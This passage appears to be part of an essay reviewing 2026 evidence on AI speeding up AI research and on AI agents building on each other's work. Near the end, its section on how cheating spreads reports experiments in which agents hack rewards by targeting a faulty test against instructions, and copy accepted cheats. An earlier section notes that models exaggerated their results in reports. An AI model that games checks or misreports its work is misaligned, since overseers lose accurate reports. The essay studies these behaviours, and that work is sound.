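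The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself), notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos, with no change in the trend, could also explain the data from public models alone. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes a steeper trend more likely.

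Anthropic made about two years of progress in one, which was not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Even if all of the extra progress had come from a single model, that model would have been about one year ahead of the old trend, and AI Impacts requires a jump of at least ten years for even a moderate discontinuity.

Outsiders can't check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it said where they depended on evidence it couldn't show.

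Figures from OpenAI also suggest that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses 13 OpenAI models and how well each predicts text from the company's own code. A model's loss measures its prediction errors, so lower is better. OpenAI's measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Loss is measured before the models practise checkable tasks, so practising for tests can't explain the improvement. But the later period is short, and a model trained on more code would do better on this measure without improving as much at everything else. Larger training runs would also lower the loss, whoever designed them.

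### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It thinks other factors mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures by April. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that is right, part of the speed-up came from a new method that would have helped whether humans or AI did the research.

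In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of AI research.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is growing no faster, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
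3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so that keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Ten times the labour corresponds to an automated share of 90% under the simple formula. It yields only twice the progress because the other inputs limit the gain. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment, makes a similar calculation in the other direction and estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress by only 15 to 20%.

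Cotra's tenfold figure can't show how much compute limits research, because she assumed the answer in the second step. A separate estimate comes from Anthropic's employees, who informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula would convert this to 3.9 times the software progress, while assuming a fixed wait for experiments would give 2.0 times. Cotra infers two or three times, which is within this range. But such self-reports are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

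Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. If labour and research compute both grew by the same factor, 45% of the extra progress would come from compute under Greenblatt's formula. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half after accounting for the extra compute. This objection is good, but the credit is hard to divide because the extra compute would have been less useful without AI to write and run the experiments.

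Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's result refutes the strictest bottleneck theories, because progress doubled while only labour sped up. If Anthropic also greatly increased the compute it used for research, the result does not refute them. Even if Davidson is right, compute could become the limit a little later, as in the third row of the table.

Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to, the second somewhat stronger and the third slightly stronger. He now expects AI to take over all of AI research sooner, but says it "could go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop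 then slowed down.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, less than outsiders had usually estimated, though a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may have used more. This evidence makes it more plausible that research labour could drive progress without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible if companies need a huge number of experiments to find a method that lets the final training run use little compute.

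### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned share sale that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended version of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

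METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted evidence, thought METR's findings already put Anthropic over the threshold. A threshold that includes expected progress is harder to verify but more useful as a warning. If the share of research that is automated is rising steadily, most of the acceleration is still to come when the pace of progress first doubles.

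In its May review, METR had made a related criticism, that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. That possibility is central to the gradual forecast, and by November METR had evidence that it was happening.

Measuring the automated share directly would help. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their compute. A list of tasks can mislead, though, if nobody knows how long each one used to take, because AI could automate 55 of 60 tasks and still leave most of the work to people.

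### Two tests of invention

AI does much worse than METR's figures might suggest when it has to invent something in AI research without help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to find a new training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

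In July, Kirgis and colleagues published a test of how well AI agents do research without a clear target. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, then asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. A summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that most other tests use narrow tasks with easily checked results, and so leave out much of what researchers do.

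These tests are small, and together they cover only one training method and two papers. The training method was also chosen after humans had already succeeded with it. Most human teams with the same budget would probably not have invented it either, so achieving 15% of its gain may be respectable. In the other test, the authors had already answered their questions in their own way and might have undervalued a different approach. Still, no agent in either test showed that it could replace a good researcher.

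### Faster progress without much invention

Anthropic can speed up its research even if its AI is poor at inventing, as long as its researchers do the inventing. In the tests, an agent had to choose a direction, notice when it was wrong and decide when it had succeeded. At Anthropic, people can do these things and leave the coding, experiments and first look at the data to AI. If coming up with ideas and making judgements took 10% of researchers' time before AI, automating everything else would let the same people do ten times as much of this work.

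The wheel experiments suggest that testing more variations could produce substantial progress. A company that can test ten times as many variations should find more good ones even if its ideas are no better. It can then copy each improvement into the next model without loss.

Another possible explanation is that AI has become much better at producing models that do well on well-specified tasks, without becoming equally better at producing models that can do research. METR's main measure covers well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest for developers to train a model to do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far METR's findings apply to more complex work. The tests of invention suggest that this explanation is partly right, but they can't show how much of the measured speed-up it accounts for, because they used released models and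 METR also looked at unreleased ones.

We should learn which possibility is right in the next year or two. If people still have to supply the 10% in the example, automation can multiply effective labour by at most ten, and Cotra's estimate suggests that Anthropic is already near that limit. The pace of progress should then level off at around twice what it was, or even fall as the easy improvements run out. If AI starts to have good ideas and judge them well, the share left to people shrinks and the pace rises steeply. Cutting that share from 10% to 5% would double effective labour again.

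METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that people can hand the last tasks over to AI as easily as the earlier ones. But forecasts can also be too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026.

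### From the laboratory to the economy

Faster AI research changes the economy only when people use what it produces. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI laboratories could take far longer to change daily life. Companies have to reorganise their work, governments have to develop expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust systems that keep changing.

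Suppose that a system capable of running an accounts department is four years away at the old pace of research, and that companies would then need five years to adopt it. Doubling the pace of research would cut the total wait from nine years to seven, and increasing it tenfold would still leave more than five. After the first doubling or so, the delay in adoption matters more than any further speedup in research.

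The economy also has weak links. If AI took over tasks that make up 30% of all work and did them instantly, and everyone it freed moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by 43%. Spread over ten years, that is about 3.6% of extra growth a year, which would be remarkable for a rich country but far from an explosion. Much faster growth would require AI to take over physical work too. In Liang's example, an AI designs a perfect drug in seconds, but the clinical trials still take years.

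Two things could shorten the delay. Unlike the steam engine, AI can help with its own adoption by connecting old software, rewriting procedures and training staff. The economy also needs less invention than AI research does. Liang argues that AI speeds up the use of existing knowledge much more than the discovery of new knowledge, and most companies and countries are far behind existing best practice. An AI that could not invent a new training method might still bring an average hospital or factory close to the level of the best ones. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work.

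The new methods may spread slowly because companies can keep them private, as Anthropic did with its redactions, and customers can use the resulting models without learning how to build them.

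## AI agents that build on each other's work

On the cultural account, AIs could become powerful as humans did if they can build on each other's work without people organizing it. Companies now run thousands of agents, and in 2026 several research groups tested what happens when agents share what they learn.

A group of agents usually finds more than a single agent does because it makes more attempts. This is parallel search, which doesn't require culture. To show that sharing helps, researchers have to compare agents that can see each other's work with agents that can't, giving both groups the same total budget. For the result to count as cumulative culture, later agents also have to build on earlier work to reach something they would not have reached from scratch.

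### A society of agents

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers at Google, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do more than any of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how the accounts served the wider economy. The researchers expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of agents, and they think the familiar picture of one mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong".

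Their direct evidence about AI comes from a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The text these models write before they answer often reads like a debate, with ideas questioned and checked from different viewpoints. Experiments that strengthened this back-and-forth showed that it helps explain why the models do well on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models debate more.

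The study suggests that argument improves reasoning, but the argument happens inside one model working on one problem, and nothing carries over to the next. This finding may even count against the forecast, since a model that can argue with itself has less need of other agents.

The rest of Evans and colleagues' case is an analogy with earlier leaps in intelligence. Those leaps connected minds that nobody could copy and whose knowledge largely died with them, whereas an AI company can copy its best system and give it a longer memory. One company can also own a whole society of agents, as OpenAI owned the 10,000 agents it used on the Navier–Stokes problem. So even if Evans and colleagues are right about intelligence, very few people could still end up with the power.

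### Henrich on AI

In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked Henrich whether AIs would be superhuman at cultural learning. Patel pointed out that a company can copy an AI along with everything it knows, and could make a thousand copies of a team that worked well. He added that enormous numbers of AIs might exchange information without putting it into words, and suggested that we would look to such AIs like the isolated Tasmanians.

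In Henrich's model of toolkits, if a skill's copying loss is seven times the variation in people's attempts, ten learners who copied perfectly would improve as fast as about 11,000 people who copied with that loss. But this assumes that the ten learners' attempts vary as much as people's do, and Henrich worries that they might not.

Henrich agreed that AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, but pointed out that many human innovations began as copying mistakes and others came from chance meetings. In Silicon Valley, companies whose employees visit the same coffee shops are more likely to cite each other's patents. Wars, pandemics and bad weather continually bring new information into human societies, and a very uniform system of AIs might get too few such shocks. Even a perfect copy of a successful company might fail ten years later because the world around it had changed.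 Henrich added that he had no strong opinions about this.

Variation seems easier to produce in software than in a human society. People who copy more exactly also vary less, but a company can keep an exact copy of a good agent while it changes another. Language models already choose their words partly at random, and Patel suggested that their mistakes may be a kind of creativity. It is harder to recognise the good variants and to keep agents exploring when they can see that another agent's method already works.

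### Records on open problems

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a program that scores solutions, a public ranking that includes the best solutions, and a forum where agents discuss ideas and failed attempts. The site opened in March 2026, and by May agents had set new records on 11 of its 15 problems. Many of the gains were tiny. The record for packing 21 circles into a rectangle, for instance, changed in the seventh decimal place.

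The most impressive result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11, where the best arrangement before EinsteinArena had 593 spheres. The agents reached 604 by using each other's work.

1. Several agents refined an arrangement of 594 spheres but got stuck while the spheres still overlapped.
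2. An agent called alpha_omega_agents found a quite different arrangement with less than a tenth as much overlap.
3. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from that arrangement and used a smoother scoring formula to cut the remaining error from about 10^−10 to 10^−50. It noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were now almost whole numbers, and rounding them made the arrangement exactly valid.
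4. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method, which took the record to 604.

KawaiiCorgi clearly built on another agent's discovery. But the open exchange between agents added only one sphere to the record, and the other ten came after the researchers set agents to work on extending it. Bianchi and colleagues also did not compare the site with equally funded agents working alone. That comparison would have been hard, because the agents' owners don't have to identify themselves or report how much they spent or how much they steered their agents.

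*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller record of how agents share. For nearly 12 days, 13 agents worked on the same problem of finding good starting values for a new language model, using 141 existing models but no training data. Nobody assigned tasks to individual agents, and they published their results, failures and ideas in Git, a tool programmers use to keep every version of their code.

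The agents made 1,703 contributions and reduced the new model's prediction error from 3.39 to 1.90, while an ordinary trained model of similar size scores about 1.0. The best method built directly or indirectly on 144 earlier contributions, and four-fifths of the links in this ancestry connected contributions from different accounts.

The agents gained surprisingly little by building on each other's work. The first 18 scored results, which took about 13 hours, produced 98% of the improvement. The other 1,106 reduced the error by only another 0.03. By the end, a new record could beat the previous one by less than the difference between running the same code on two kinds of chip.

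The agents had also converged on one approach, much as Henrich feared. After five days, the researchers added a display of neglected ideas and told eight of the agents to consult it. Within three hours, one of the eight set a new record using a part of the model that earlier record-holders had left switched off. Zhang and colleagues say a matched comparison is still needed to measure the effect of sharing. Thirteen agents working separately might have come close to the same result, given how much a few agents achieved on the first day.

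### The same budget with and without sharing

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) compared groups of agents that could watch each other with groups that couldn't. They counted every token (a word or part of a word) that each agent used.

In the first experiment, ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at another agent's last choice and its payoff. Agents that used a simple formula instead of a language model earned more when they could watch others, which showed that watching could help. But three small language models earned 30 to 52% less per token when they could watch others than when they worked alone, although only the largest of these drops was statistically reliable.

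When agents running GPT-OSS-20B copied an option, 93% of the time it was better than anything they had found themselves. But once they had seen a good option, they largely stopped looking for a better one. Some agents also spent so long deciding whom to copy that they ran out of tokens. Agents running Qwen failed to choose anything in 19% of rounds, compared with 2% when they worked alone.

In the second experiment, groups of five agents wrote instructions for themselves, revised them and could copy each other's. At equal cost, sharing raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with one model and 1.0 with the other, and both differences could be due to chance. Most of the final instructions had been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again. These agents therefore had the ratchet's mechanism, but it gave them no clear advantage over working alone.

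Lost variety may be part of the reason. With GPT-OSS-120B, all five agents' final instructions typically descended from a single early idea, while agents working alone ended with almost five separate ones. Agents running GLM-5.3-Flash scored 2.4 points higher when their four chances to copy were spread over the whole run than when all four came early. Jha and colleagues explain that waiting gives others time to produce something worth copying, which is the human start-up problem on a small scale. But all these models are much weaker than the ones now proving theorems, and stronger models may be better at deciding when to copy.

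Another option is to take that decision away from the agents. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players combine elements to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. Ten simulated players, designed to choose roughly as people do, each had 150 moves. The score was the number of different elements the group discovered. A language model wrote and improved programs that determined which discoveries were passed on, to whom and when.

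The researchers ran this search five times. Each time, the best program beat all five standard arrangements, including one with no sharing. Its lead over the best of them averaged 33% and reached 37%. Every group had the same number of players and moves, so here sharing did beat the same amount of work done alone. When language models played the game, the lead was 16%.

The benefit of sharing depended on what the programs shared. When the researchers replayed the best programs with the same senders, receivers and timing but picked the messages at random, the average score fell from 88 elements to 67, about the same as with no sharing. Some of the programs told a player about a failed combination only if the player owned both ingredients and might otherwise have wasted a move on it. Several also let separate groups specialise before they exchanged discoveries.

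The comparison leaves out what these advantages required. The programs could see what every player knew, and the researchers tried hundreds of programs to find the good ones. Colas and colleagues also used a game with fixed rules, in which a combination either works or doesn't. Even so, their results support the claim by Evans and colleagues that agents' institutions deserve as much effort as the agents themselves.

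### Notes that outlive their authors

Human culture has to survive the deaths of the people who carry it. In *TerraLingua* (2026), each agent lived on a grid for at most 100 time steps. Agents looked for food, had offspring and left written notes that later agents could read and change. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps per run. The table gives the averages for five versions.

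| Version | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, with scarce food | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents with a longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Notes that nobody could read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The researchers used a second language model to judge which earlier notes each note drew on. In the basic version, the longest chain of notes had about 175 links, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. Agents told to be creative wrote the most but neglected to eat. The researchers conclude that culture accumulates only when agents can read each other's notes, face some scarcity, and get neither too much information nor too much encouragement to invent.

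However, the population lasted longest when nobody could read the notes. The researchers suggest that this was because the agents had less to think about. Inherited techniques helped the Inuit survive, but there is no sign that the notes did the same for the agents. Many of the notes were greetings, lists of food locations or manifestos, and in the basic version only 0.4% scored above low for novelty. A chain of 175 such notes is evidence that agents rewrite each other's texts, but not that the texts get better. The study also had no task on which to compare the group with agents working alone with the same resources.

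An earlier experiment, described in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), did have a measurable outcome. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations of agents through a game about giving to others. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation and payoffs rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and with GPT-4o cooperation fell. Advice can therefore help later generations, at least with some models, but the design could not rule out that new strategies tended to drift in one direction. It also had no comparison with agents working alone, since the game is about how agents treat each other.

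### How cheating spreads

Agents that copy whatever works may also copy cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that targeted particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents shared a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

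Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. One varied how many accepted cheats the agents could see. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is probably so high because the agents knew their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 Luna agents cheated after reading a sentence that said so, compared with 4 of 68 that hadn't read it. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

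Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test, which no honest solution could pass. Early warnings worked better. When the record carried no verdict, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater's work, but only 12 did after an honest agent had posted a warning, and only 2 after two warnings. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

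EinsteinArena had a milder form of this problem, and its researchers repeatedly had to strengthen their scoring programs to exclude invalid solutions. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

The evidence that cheating builds up over generations is much weaker than the evidence that it spreads. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for other agents. But when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but on the next problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating might last longer if a company trained its next model on the accepted work, but Vaid did not test this.

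### Would crossing the threshold be a jump?

Agents today build on each other's work, but most of their gains still seem to come from parallel search. In these experiments, agents that shared their work clearly outperformed agents working alone on the same budget only when a specially designed program controlled the sharing. A better example of lasting improvement comes from mathematics, where one of OpenAI's new proofs relies on two others from the same release. AIs will probably become able to accumulate knowledge by themselves in one field after another, starting with those where results can be checked easily and reliably.

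Crossing that threshold would not in itself be a discontinuity, because the AIs would know hardly more on the first day than they did the day before. The amount of knowledge that AIs had built up on their own would rise from zero, but AI Impacts doesn't count a first step up from zero as a discontinuity.

A discontinuity would require a way of sharing that suddenly made agents vastly more productive. In the game of combining elements, better sharing got 37% more out of the same agents. If AI efficiency was already rising tenfold a year, as Davidson has heard rumoured, a gain of that size would equal about seven weeks of progress. A jump equal to ten years of progress at that rate would take a ten-billion-fold gain.

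Narrower measures can jump more easily. The kissing number record in 11 dimensions rose from 582 to 593 in about 45 years, and then EinsteinArena's agents and their successors added another 11 within months. Counted as one advance, that is a moderate discontinuity, equal to more than 40 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the mathematician Mikhail Ganzhinov had raised the record from 582 to 592 in a single step in 2022, so it was moving in jumps before any agents shared their work.
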